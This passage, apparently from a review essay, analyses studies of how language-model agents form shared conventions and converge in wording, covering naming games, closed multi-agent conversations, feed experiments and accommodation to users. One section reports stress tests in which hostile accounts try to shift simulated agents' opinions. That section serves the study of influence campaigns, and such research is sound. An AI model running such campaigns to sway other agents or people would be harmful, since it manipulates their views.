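Later work from the same group, by Flint and colleagues, gives a better answer by showing that agreement doesn't depend on deleting memories after a match. In their model, an agent's memory is a sliding window that adds each new interaction and drops the oldest once it is full. A match deletes nothing, yet populations still reached agreement for almost every pair of words.

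Nor does discarding guarantee agreement. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, kept the minimal game's rules and left the model a single decision. The hearer's model received its list of words and the speaker's word, and answered yes or no. After a yes, both agents kept only that word. After a no, the hearer added the word if it was new. Let π be the probability of a yes when the word is already on the list, and φ the probability when it isn't. For two words in a large population, one word pulls ahead if

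3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

When φ is zero, this condition reduces to π > 1/3, the limit in the naming game when agents only sometimes discard rival words.

The three small models that De Nobili and colleagues tested behaved very differently. Mistral 7B came close to the ideal of π = 1 and φ = 0. Llama 3.1 8B often accepted unknown words, especially at high temperatures (the temperature sets how random a model's output is). Phi-3 14B often rejected words that were on its list. According to the paper's abstract, every model always reached agreement, but 150 Phi-3 agents at the lowest temperature had not agreed after 175,000 interactions and still held more than 30 words each. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked whether to "add" the word to the list, which is an odd way to find out whether the word was already there. De Nobili and colleagues tried no other phrasing.

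Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that data leakage does not explain the agreement, because the models did not know they were in a group. They asked several models, five times each, whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. If the agents had followed the textbook advice for two players, each would have stuck to its first successful letter. Different pairs would have settled on different letters, and the population would never have agreed.

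This is a good argument against the idea that agents were aiming for a known group outcome, but a weaker one against the idea that they had learned how to play. The memory table shows that they followed the textbook advice almost perfectly after a success. The population could agree because they also gave way after a failure, which they may also have learned from the literature.

The reply also argues that agents following a fixed script would have ignored the committed minorities and kept the established letter. The agents' switch to the minority's letter again rules out a fixed script, but agents that had learned to copy their partner after a failure would also yield to a persistent minority.

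The best evidence in the reply is that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q on their own. No textbook on coordination predicts that a group will give up an arrangement that works, and populations of the other models tested did not. The result must come from how Llama 3.1 responds to particular letters. Those responses came from training, but probably not from text about naming games.

The reply therefore rebuts the claim that agents replayed a known result. It can't show that the literature had no influence on how they played, and Barrie and Törnberg doubt that anyone can show this without controlling the training data. This matters less for judging coordination, because people also learn how to play from others. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students reached equilibrium more often than other people. Agents coordinate if their choices depend on one another because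 matching serves an aim. It is well established that the agents' choices depended on one another, but less certain that this served an aim, because Ashery and colleagues always used the same payoffs. Agents that merely tended to copy letters from their prompts might have reached the same agreement even if the points had no effect on their choices.

### A replication with small models

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the game with twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. As before, 24 agents chose among ten names and remembered five interactions. The agents formed conventions with ten of the twelve models.

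Six of the models appeared to reach a convention instantly. They passed the test for one after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Bin Tareaf had kept complete records for five of these models, and in all five the first twenty interactions were all matches. By chance, only one interaction in ten would be a match. The models had not negotiated, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that they had retrieved an existing convention rather than formed a new one.

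A flaw in the experiment was part of the explanation. Every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and the agents had all picked the first. The software also counted any unreadable answer as the first name. When each agent got its own random order, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree, so some negotiation took place. They still ended on the same name, so they shared a preference for the name itself and not only for its position. Agents running another model, Qwen2.5 7B, now agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. Ashery and colleagues had avoided the problem by shuffling the letters for every agent at every interaction.

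The minimal naming game took a median of 2,076 interactions to reach agreement in the same environment, so the models agreed at least twice as fast even with shuffled lists. A shared preference would explain much of this speed.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that agents gained by choosing different names. The paper reports that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form, and counts it as a sign of robustness. If agents kept matching even when it lost them points, the result is better evidence against coordination, because agreeing would have served no purpose of their own.

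Small changes to the prompt could determine whether a convention formed. Phi-3 formed one in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same description in a table. Llama 3.1 8B never formed one under the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt described the agent as self-interested. A model's success or failure in reaching agreement under one prompt may therefore not hold under another. Whether an agent said it recognised the game did not predict how it played any of the five games that Bin Tareaf studied, which weakens the test that Barrie and Törnberg proposed.

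### Larger groups agree on the same word

Running a model for every choice is expensive, so Flint and colleagues studied group size by simulating agents from stored probabilities. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, and they recorded a model's probabilities for the two words in each one. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words that people associate with stereotypes, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young".

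Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The word a population settled on also depended on the model. Single agents of QwQ, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

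The same word won more often in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs across four populations of increasing size. The size at which one word began to win every time varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while chance could still decide the outcome for QwQ with "Black" and "White" in populations of nearly 10,000.

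This happens because a few lucky matches can carry a small group to either word, while in a large group luck averages out and only the agents' typical responses matter. Flint and colleagues express the limit of a very large population as an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

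dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term covers agents that lose memory k when they interact, and the sum covers agents that acquire it. The equation contains no randomness, so the same starting state always leads to the same outcome. The population can usually settle only when all agents agree on one of the two words. For most models and word pairs, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable state, or agreement on either word is stable and the population starts closer to agreement on the favoured one.

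A few populations never agreed on one word. Large groups of Llama agents kept using both "old" and "young", and both "less" and "more", indefinitely.

### Fixed neighbours and well-placed minorities

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored probabilities from the same four models to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks. In one network, every agent had four fixed neighbours. Other networks had a few hubs with many links.

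For 42 combinations of a model and a pair of words, the agents agreed on one word in every run on every network. In 40 of these combinations, the same word won most runs on every network, and both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The network can therefore change which word usually wins, and the new winner then wins more consistently in larger populations.

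Fixed neighbours usually slowed agreement, in one case by a factor of twelve. But they let Llama populations agree on "young" or "old", which never happened when any two agents could meet. When the software reshuffled the links before every interaction, the agreement disappeared, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. Passaro and colleagues say memory length also matters, citing *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), an experiment with ten letters and 16 agents that each had three neighbours.

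The share of the population that a committed minority needed depended heavily on its members' positions in the network. In the network with the largest hubs, the median share was 16% for members in random positions, 35% for members with few links, and 3% for members at the hubs. Fixed neighbours lowered the share that a randomly placed minority needed in GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations, but raised the share needed to overturn Llama's favoured words from 24% to 31%.

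None of these studies settles how the strongest models of 2026 would play. Passaro and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Bin Tareaf used small ones. Flint and colleagues ran every agent in a simulated population on the same model. On a forum where agents run on several models, the models' biases toward different words might cancel out, or all the agents might adopt the word that the most common model favors.

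### When the same word wins every run

In the minimal naming game, different winners in different runs are strong evidence that agents influenced one another. In Claude's populations, all the agents in a run agreed, sometimes on M and sometimes on Q. In Llama 3's populations, M won every time, although the agents influenced one another just as much, so a repeated winner is hardly any evidence against influence.

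The test also becomes less useful as groups grow, because a large population of one model will usually pick the same word every time. If three separate groups of thousands of copies of the same model all start calling a fault "drift", an observer can't tell from the word alone whether the copies adjusted to one another or would each have written it anyway.

In a laboratory, researchers can also separate these cases by checking what copies choose before they read anything from the others and how often pairs match at the start. Llama 3 agents initially split about evenly between Q and M, so 24 agents choosing independently would almost never all pick M. In the experiments by Ashery and colleagues, matches were rare at first and became common, as expected if agents adjust to one another. In Bin Tareaf's five fastest models, every pair matched from the first interaction, so the agents had no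 mismatches to correct.

Both observations require a record from the start, before the agents settle on a word. A researcher who first notices a word on a forum when everyone is using it has missed the period in which the two explanations differ.

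## Closed conversations between language models

Naming games reward agents for matching each other. Kong and colleagues instead studied conversations in which the agents had no task, no points and nothing to agree on. They recorded these conversations from the first message and found that they still narrowed. A single model on its own followed much the same course, so exchange between agents may not be needed to explain the narrowing.

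### A thousand rounds without a topic

In the main experiment, three copies of one model shared a conversation for 1,000 rounds. The prompt gave each copy a name and told it that it existed in an "infinite space with no constraints or rules", where it could act alone or with others. In every round the copies wrote in random order, up to 200 tokens at a time. A separate model judged whether each message addressed the other copies. If it did, the software passed it on for them to answer. Each copy's context window held the latest rounds and some older messages that the software retrieved from a store. The conversation was closed because nothing from outside entered it. The researchers did 15 runs, three with each of five models, from the small Phi-4 to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

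The agents kept using new words, and after 500 rounds the average run contained 3,572 different words, slightly more than the 3,382 expected from drawing words at random with the same frequencies. In the last 200 rounds, agents introduced new words at twice the expected rate. This excess is weaker evidence of inventiveness than it looks, because the frequencies come from the finished run. A random redraw of the same length has a 37% chance of missing any given word that occurs only once, so the expected count is bound to fall below the actual count near the end.

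Meaning changed much less. Kong and colleagues found that ten-round blocks of text from the last 500 rounds had an average cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first block. Long blocks average out the differences between messages, which keeps such distances small. When they compared single messages, the models' 92nd message was on average 0.458 from the first.

The distance from the first block rose early and then levelled off, but this doesn't show that the conversation narrowed. If a model wrote every block without reading its earlier text, the second block would already be about as far from the first as the hundredth. Measures that don't use the first block are better evidence. The normalised Vendi Score fell slightly, from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. A topic model, which uses word counts and no embeddings, showed a clearer change, with the effective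 number of topics in a block falling from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100. The researchers repeated this analysis with six numbers of topics and ten random starts for each, and the topics narrowed in all 60 combinations.

However, every block pools the text of all three agents, and none of these measures compares one agent with another. The experiment therefore shows that whole conversations narrowed, but not whether the agents' writing became more alike.

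It also suggests that much of the language came from the model itself. A program trained on shorter conversations identified which of the five models had written a round's text 97% of the time, and it was no less accurate late in the runs than early. Each model kept a recognisable style for 1,000 rounds, as one would expect if much of the similarity between its copies has a common source.

### The same questions on Reddit

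Kong and colleagues gave each of six questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit to groups of three agents, then compared 20,000 tokens of the agents' discussion with 20,000 tokens of people's comments. The average distance from the opening text was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for the agents. The normalised Vendi Scores were 0.562 for people and 0.249 for the agents. The researchers calculated this score on 20 pieces of text at a time, so people's comments were as varied as about 11 completely different pieces, and the agents' discussion as varied as about 5.

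Many more people than agents took part, and more authors usually bring more variety. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the differences to 0.126 and 0.225, but with only six questions the second estimate is very uncertain. r/AskReddit threads are also unusual conversations, because many people answer the opening question without reading the other answers. Sorting the comments by time also mixes separate exchanges together.

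A larger comparison, between 2,000 Reddit threads and the models' conversations without a topic, shows that most of the gap existed before the agents had much of a conversation to influence them. At the second message, the distance from the first message was 0.690 for people and 0.283 for models. By the 92nd, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458, so the gap had narrowed because the models had moved further than people since the second message. In the matched discussions, the Vendi Score rose by 0.025 for people and fell by 0.015 for models, but these changes are small compared with the gap of 0.313.

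### More words, less meaning

A higher temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Phi-4's conversations about 36-fold, but the conversations stayed closer to their first block (the average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02) and separate runs became more alike (the distance between them fell from 0.45 to 0.02). GPT-4-mini showed the same pattern, with a vocabulary 21 times as large.

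The transcripts suggest why. At a temperature of 2, they consist largely of word fragments, computer code and text in several languages. Each new fragment counts as a new word, but an embedding model probably represents different collections of fragments in similar ways. The agents had become incoherent rather than reached agreement. With DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a temperature of 2 produced no statistically clear fall in either distance, and Kong and colleagues do not claim that raising the temperature generally narrows the range of meaning. Intermediate temperatures usually produced the most movement within a run.

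At a temperature of 0, the software adds no randomness to the choice of tokens, yet Phi-4's runs still differed by 0.45. The runs had started with different random names for the agents, and the conversation seems to have enlarged such small differences. Separate groups of agents can therefore diverge without having negotiated anything.

### Thirteen attempts to keep a conversation broad

Temperature was one of thirteen things that Kong and colleagues changed, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds with three runs per model.

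- Text generation: besides the temperature, they changed the maximum length of messages and made the software avoid tokens that led back towards recent messages.
- Memory: they switched off the long-term store, or retrieved a wider spread of old messages from it.
- Instructions: they tried six other prompts, including one that told agents not to repeat earlier themes and one that gave them the biographies of well-known scholars.
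- Participants and setting: they mixed three different models, changed the number of agents, used two other software frameworks, and inserted unrelated passages every 30 rounds.
- The model itself: they used versions with fewer safety restrictions, reduced one model's tendency to agree, and retrained another with rewards for diversity.

None of these reliably kept the meaning broad, but with only three runs per model, a real effect could easily go undetected. Moving Phi-4 to the AutoGen framework raised its distance from the first block by 0.20, which is large compared with the 0.192 in the main experiment, but the increase was not statistically significant. The instruction against repetition raised the distance in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09. No single increase was significant, but that isn't enough to conclude that instructions cannot help.

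Retraining was the one apparent exception. The researchers retrained Qwen-7B during the conversation, rewarding it for moving away from recent messages, early messages and the other agents' messages. Its separate runs moved further apart, by 0.26. The main text reports no significant gain within runs, but the supplementary results show a large one of 0.40 when measured from the first block. Measured from the second block, the gain is only 0.09 and not significant, so nearly all the movement came at the start. The transcripts had degenerated into nonsense, with each run repeating its own set of tokens. One consisted largely of variations on "next step" in English and Chinese.

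### One model with nobody to talk to

In the most important control for the question of coordination, Kong and colleagues deleted every reference to other agents from the prompt and had one copy of a model write alone for 200 rounds, with the same settings and the same memory of earlier text. They ran this three times with each of four models. The text again moved away from its first block, and then the movement slowed.

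The table shows how the average distances with one agent differed from those with three. A negative number means that the text was less diverse when the model wrote alone.

| Model | Distance from the first block | Distance between separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Phi-4 | −0.06 | −0.28 |

None of the differences in the middle column is statistically significant, but the differences for GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4 in the last column are. For these two models, separate runs were more alike when the model wrote alone, so conversation seems to have made the runs differ more. This may be because each conversation had three agents with random names speaking in random order, which gave the runs more chances to diverge.

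A conversation that shifts at first and then settles is therefore poor evidence of coordination, or even of influence between agents, since a lone agent can produce the same pattern by repeating itself. Suppose such an agent's notes contain the words "wobble" and "drift" once each. Whenever the agent needs a word for the fault, it picks one of the occurrences in its notes at random and writes that word down again. If it first picks "drift", that word's share rises from 50% to 67%. Once the notes contain 100 occurrences, another pick changes the share by less than one percentage point, so the agent's usage settles.

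Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, every share of "drift" between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so another run of the same agent may settle on a very different share. A language model doesn't choose words in exact proportion to how often they appear in its notes, and its context window is limited, but the urn shows that a lasting habit can form without another agent's influence or any purpose behind it.

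If ten agents each wrote alone from such an urn, they would form ten separate habits, so a shared habit needs another cause. In the three-agent conversations, that cause could have been that the agents ran on the same model, that they read one another's messages, or both.

The control also can't rule out that partners have an effect. Three agents might settle for a different reason than one does, and there may be an effect too small for three runs to detect. A stricter test would measure whether three agents in conversation end up more alike than three that write separately. Kong and colleagues do not report how similar the agents within a conversation were, so their results can't be used for this comparison. Experiments that vary whether agents see their peers' posts are better suited to testing whether partners have an effect.

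### The proposed mechanism

Kong and colleagues propose that in a closed conversation, each message becomes input for later ones, so expressions that are already common become more likely and rare ones disappear. They call this a candidate mechanism, and the evidence for its parts varies in strength.

The researchers' first evidence is that rare words disappeared more often than common ones. Of the most frequent words in the early rounds, 92% were still in use after 200 rounds, compared with 17% of the rarest. But rare words are absent from most stretches of any text, so some gap is inevitable. Randomly reshuffling the same words would show how large a gap to expect by chance, but the researchers don't report that figure.

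The researchers also looked inside a model. Language models contain attention heads, small components that draw information from earlier parts of the text. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "slow drift" appeared earlier in a conversation, an induction head makes "drift" more likely the next time "slow" appears. When the researchers replayed transcripts through Llama 3 8B, the usual continuation was typically about 50 times as probable as the alternatives that had also occurred, and it was the model's top prediction in 61% of 759 cases.

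This shows that the model can copy from the conversation's history, but induction heads do the same in any text with repetition. The heads' attention to the usual continuations grew only modestly over the conversation. The researchers did not test whether conversations stayed broader with the heads switched off, so the evidence for a causal role is indirect. Switching off GPT-4-mini's long-term memory made its conversations less diverse, even though less of the old text was brought back. The most recent messages, however, remained in the context window.

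The best evidence comes from a file-compression test. A compression program shrinks a block of text more if it has already processed similar text. Late blocks compressed better after the program had processed their own run's history than after it had processed the history of another run of the same model, and this advantage grew over time. The shared model can't explain the difference, because it produced both histories. The test can't distinguish an agent that repeats itself from one that repeats its partners, because the history includes text from all of them.

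The researchers also tested whether agents converge because they are too agreeable. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B, which cut its measured preference for agreeing by 58%. The altered model even began its answer to whether 2+2=4 with "No", yet its conversations were no more diverse. Agreeableness of that kind is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of convergence, at least in this small model.

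### Simulated chatrooms and human chats

Agents with different roles and a set topic also produce uniform conversations. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) compared chats by eight models with PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of conversations between pairs of paid participants. The agents' messages were closer in meaning to the other speaker's preceding message, and to the same agent's own previous message, than people's were. The agents were also more positive and disagreed less.

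Subjects introduced early lasted longer in the simulated chats. In one example, an agent mentions a park, and the others go on to talk about picnics and relaxing there without suggesting anywhere else. A topic that the agents introduce themselves can therefore keep their vocabulary similar for the rest of a chat. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, gave less weight to the opening subject than the other models did.

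The instructions to the human volunteers may explain part of the difference. In PersonaChat each person had to play a different character, and in TopicalChat the partners sometimes had different facts to read. Both gave people something new to say. Among models, debate topics led to the most similar messages. Different agents' messages were also more alike when models had written the agents' roles than when people had.

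Bian and colleagues also found that similarity rose over the first 30 turns of the simulated chats, and that an agent's messages resembled its own earlier ones more than they resembled other agents'. Self-repetition would explain much of that, but it explains the results for group size less well. In chats of 2 to 32 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between agents fell as groups grew to four participants and then rose. Each agent's similarity to its own messages peaked at about eight participants. As groups grew beyond that, agents repeated themselves less but resembled one another more, so something they shared must have contributed to the resemblance. It could have been adaptation, or just the topic and the longer common thread.

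### Where variety lasts

Agents outside closed conversations can receive new material, and some seem to keep producing varied output. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied 30,076 regularly active agents on Moltbook. Two of the researchers had also worked on the closed conversations. Over the weeks, individual agents' output became less diverse and slightly more similar to other agents' output, but a minority kept scoring high on novelty. Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 suggest that the owners of high-novelty agents value novelty, supply unusual material and change that material when the output becomes repetitive.

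The researchers chose these agents for their high novelty scores, so the interviews can't establish that the owners' efforts caused those scores. The scores also rank each agent against others active in the same week, so an agent can keep its rank while its writing narrows if the others' writing narrows too. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes sustaining diversity as a recurring challenge, addresses it differently, by simulating a world in which agents compete for limited resources, reproduce and pass on a culture.

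All these comparisons of meaning rely on embeddings. Kong and colleagues checked theirs by having two other language models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. The ratings agreed well with the distances (correlations of −0.86 and −0.72), but no people rated the pairs, and the rating models may share some of the embedding model's weaknesses. Lai and colleagues caution that embedding distance also varies with topic, genre, length and the characteristic phrasing of models. The topic model partly guards against these problems in the closed conversations because it found narrowing from word counts alone. It cannot show whether agents that stayed on one subject still had something new to say about it.

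## Experiments on whether agents take up each other's words

Text from a single model can become less varied over time, much as a conversation between agents can, so a loss of variety doesn't by itself show that agents influence one another. Testing for influence requires comparing agents that can read their peers' writing with agents that can't. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) made this comparison on a small simulated social platform.

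### Twelve agents and a feed

In each trial, 12 agents ran on the same model and discussed one question about how social platforms should work, such as whether they should label AI-generated content. Each agent had a persona and a starting opinion, with two agents at each of six levels from strong support to strong opposition. In each of six rounds, each agent wrote a post of at most 180 characters, stated its current opinion, and voted on up to five other agents' posts.

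Agents in the control trials saw only the question and their persona. In the feed trials, each agent also saw five of its peers' posts from the previous round, most liked first. Two other kinds of trial added accounts that pushed one side of the question.

Usman and Williamson ran all four kinds of trial with every combination of seven open models, four questions and four random seeds, for a total of 448 trials. The four trials that share a model, question and seed form a matched block, giving 112 blocks. A shared model and a shared topic, two of the usual alternative explanations for similar writing, also make the control agents write alike, so any extra similarity in the feed trials should come from the feed.

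The researchers measured similarity as the average TF-IDF cosine between the 12 agents' final posts. They analysed four small models as a core panel and three larger variants separately.

| Models | Blocks | Rise in similarity with the feed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core panel | 64 | 0.0082 | 0.0043 to 0.0121 |
| Larger variants | 48 | 0.0109 | 0.0069 to 0.0151 |

These rises are small. Twelve posts form 66 pairs, so raising one pair's cosine from 0 to 0.54 and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the average by 0.0082. The measure may understate the effect, because the researchers calculated the TF-IDF weights separately for each trial's final posts, which gives the least weight to words that all 12 agents share. The rises are unlikely to be due to chance. Usman and Williamson did not correct for the number of outcomes they tested, but the p-values (about 1 in 10,000 for the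 core panel and 1 in a million for the larger variants) would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

When agents saw the feed, similarity rose with six of the seven models and fell slightly with Gemma 4 E4B, a core model. It rose most with the two Qwen models, and average similarity rose for all four questions in both panels. Even the larger variants have at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial models.

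The feed both showed agents their peers' posts and put the most popular ones first. Reading any five posts might have been enough to produce the rise. But the ranking may have mattered too, since likes can put the same few posts in front of every agent, and the agents then respond to the same words. Usman and Williamson recommend adding a feed without ranking to separate the effect of ranking from that of reading posts.

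Even that comparison would be complicated, because the feed is part of the model's prompt and a post's rank also determines its position there. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), simulated users engaged mostly with posts at the top of the feed, which may reflect prompt order as much as rank.

*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) also used agents that could not communicate as a comparison, but its results were less consistent. GPT-4o agents in groups of five produced more uniform output when they saw one another's work, but agents in groups of three did not. The effect's size also varied 24-fold between models, partly because of formatting quirks in DeepSeek's output.

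### Whether opinions moved as well

Agents that use the same words may still disagree. For each trial, Usman and Williamson measured the share of agents starting on one particular side that were still on it at the end. In the core panel, the feed lowered that share by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.8. Most of the fall came from Qwen 3.5 4B, where the share dropped by 12.5 points. In the larger variants it fell by 1.0 point, with an interval that includes zero. The feed made wording more alike with most of the models but did not cause a general shift of opinion.

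The remaining trials tested whether several accounts pushing the same argument persuade agents better than one account does. In some trials, one hostile account wrote one post per round. In others, four hostile accounts each wrote their own version from the same instructions. Every ordinary agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones in each of the last five rounds. Both designs therefore delivered 60 hostile impressions per trial, whereas in observational data a campaign with more accounts usually also reaches more people.

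The researchers measured how far the agents' average opinion moved towards the hostile side, on a scale from −3 to +3. In the core panel, four accounts moved it 0.057 further than one did (interval −0.009 to 0.125). That is less than the 0.083 the average moves when one of the 12 agents changes its opinion by one step. In the larger variants, four accounts moved it 0.040 less than one did (interval −0.113 to 0.035). The researchers had decided beforehand to claim an advantage only if it also appeared in at least three of the four core models and two thirds of the questions. It appeared in three models but only two of the four questions.

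This is a fair test of one narrow claim, that the same amount of exposure persuades better when it comes from several sources. It doesn't show that coordinated campaigns are harmless. Because each feed was limited to one hostile post, no agent ever saw two of the four accounts agreeing side by side, which is one of the more obvious ways a campaign could persuade someone. Real campaigns can also reach more readers or aim different arguments at different groups.

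### Three failed ways of reading opinions from text

In the main experiment, Usman and Williamson had agents report their opinions by choosing from a fixed set of levels. In an earlier, exploratory stage of 80 trials with two small models, they had tried three methods of detecting whether agents repeated a piece of misinformation. Each method failed in a different way, which gave them reason to prefer fixed levels to inferring opinions from posts.

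The researchers first used a program that looked for posts containing all of a set of keywords. It found none, although agents had closely restated the claim in other words. They then tried embeddings, which detected the paraphrases but confused posts endorsing the claim with posts rebutting it. Finally, two language models judged whether each post supported the claim, and agreed on only 43.6% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.258. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed on about 24% of the labels by chance. The judges also disagreed about the direction of the countermeasures' effect, so the researchers gave up ranking the countermeasures.

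The TF-IDF score in the main experiment can't distinguish endorsement from rebuttal either, so it can rise while opinions stay apart.

### Comparing a model's reply with a person's

The feed experiment measured similarity across a whole group. Studies of accommodation, the tendency of speakers to adjust their language to their partner's, examine single replies. A shared topic also makes replies similar, so these studies need baselines that separate its effect from accommodation.

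Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took dialogues between two people and had a model replace one of them from the sixth turn onwards. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written for language learners. The researchers compared the preceding turn with each model's reply, the person's original reply and an utterance from a random other dialogue. If a model's reply resembles the preceding turn more than the random utterance does, the model is following its context. If it also resembles that turn more than the person's reply does, the model is following its context more closely than the person did at the same point.

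The researchers tested 16 models, eight that had only been pretrained on text and the same eight after further training to follow instructions. In about 85% of combinations of model and dialogue collection, the models reused significantly more of the preceding turn's words than the random utterances did. In 79% they also reused significantly more than the people had. Instruction-tuned models generally copied less than pretrained ones but repeated more names. Names were much more likely to recur from the latest turn than from earlier ones.

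Pretrained models seemed to match their partners' use of quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", better than people did, but this was partly an artefact. The largest pretrained Llama model used few quantifiers, whether or not the preceding turn contained any. Most turns contain none, and two texts without quantifiers count as a match, so a model that uses few quantifiers will often match its partner without copying.

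Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, found a similar problem when she reanalysed the everyday dialogues for grammar. Every instruction-tuned model reused more of the preceding turn's grammatical patterns than the original human reply did. But these models' replies also overlapped more with unrelated turns, and they contained more grammatical structure in total, which gives more opportunities for overlap. After Eberstadt controlled for the amount of structure, three of the eight instruction-tuned models no longer differed detectably from people. The pretrained models, which had looked close to human before this adjustment, now had about twice the human odds of reusing a pattern.

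### ChatGPT and its users

Replacing turns in old dialogues is artificial, because the other person never responds to the model. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations between ChatGPT and its users in eight languages. Her score is the difference between two probabilities:

score = P(reply contains the word, given that the preceding message does) − P(reply contains the word)

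If "file" appears in 60% of the replies to messages that contain it, but in only 10% of all replies, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means that a reply is equally likely to contain the word whether or not the preceding message did.

For 100 common nouns in the English conversations, ChatGPT scored 0.442 on average and its users scored 0.141. People talking to other people scored 0.132 in the everyday dialogues and just over 0.10 in technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Users followed ChatGPT's nouns about as much as people follow one another's, and ChatGPT followed its users' nouns about three times as much. For function words, such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 and users averaged 0.035. ChatGPT scored higher than its users on nouns and on the function-word average in all eight languages.

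The gap between 0.442 and 0.141 probably overstates the difference in adaptation, because the score also depends on how often each side uses a word. Suppose one conversation in ten is about files. In those conversations, each ChatGPT reply has a 90% chance of containing "file" and each user message a 30% chance, whatever the other side has just written. Neither side uses the word in the other conversations. If the baseline covers all conversations, as Blevins's description suggests, ChatGPT scores 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 and users score 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. ChatGPT's score is three times as high, although neither side adapts to the other.

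Long replies would create such a gap, and the English ChatGPT conversations contain about ten times as much text per exchange as the Ubuntu chats. The scores are good evidence that ChatGPT's nouns depend on what the conversation is about, but they don't show how much of that dependence is adaptation. The conversations also come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

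In the earlier study, Blevins and her colleagues doubt that models copy for the same reasons people do. They suggest that the copying comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue documents that mostly have a single author and a consistent style.

### When both partners are agents

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 GPT-4o agents different styles of speaking and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. They took grammatical patterns from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. As an unusually strict baseline, they made the same check on agents from other conversations. The odds of finding the pattern were about 22% higher for the actual partner, compared with 26% in telephone calls between people.

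This comparison rules out more alternative explanations than most. All the agents ran on the same model and discussed the same question, and an agent's own earlier text did not count. Partners may still have moved to the same subtopic, but adaptation is the most plausible explanation for much of the effect.

Agents can also use the same expressions without having picked them up from each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one describes an abstract shape and the other has to pick it out. They then built artificial pairs from agents that had described the same shape at a similar stage but in different games. In both the real and the artificial pairs, an average of about 98% of an agent's turns contained an expression it shared with its partner. Among people, about one turn in five contained a shared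 expression in real pairs, and hardly any did in artificial ones.

The result for agents is less conclusive than it looks because their turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so nearly every turn was bound to contain something shared. With the measure already at 98%, a partner's influence could barely raise it.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found better evidence that GPT-5 agents use their earlier exchanges with each other. In a similar game with ten shapes, pairs of agents identified 56% correctly the first time through and 99% by the fourth. Descriptions of a shape also stayed more similar after a successful round than after a failed one. This would be expected if partners keep whatever works, although shapes that are easy to identify may also be easy to describe consistently. The agents hardly shortened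 their descriptions, from 58 words to 56, whereas people went from 20 words to 6.

These games are closer to coordination than the feed is, because the players succeed only if they understand each other. Usman and Williamson's agents gained nothing by writing alike, so their similarity is evidence of adaptation but not of a shared goal.

### After the conversation ends

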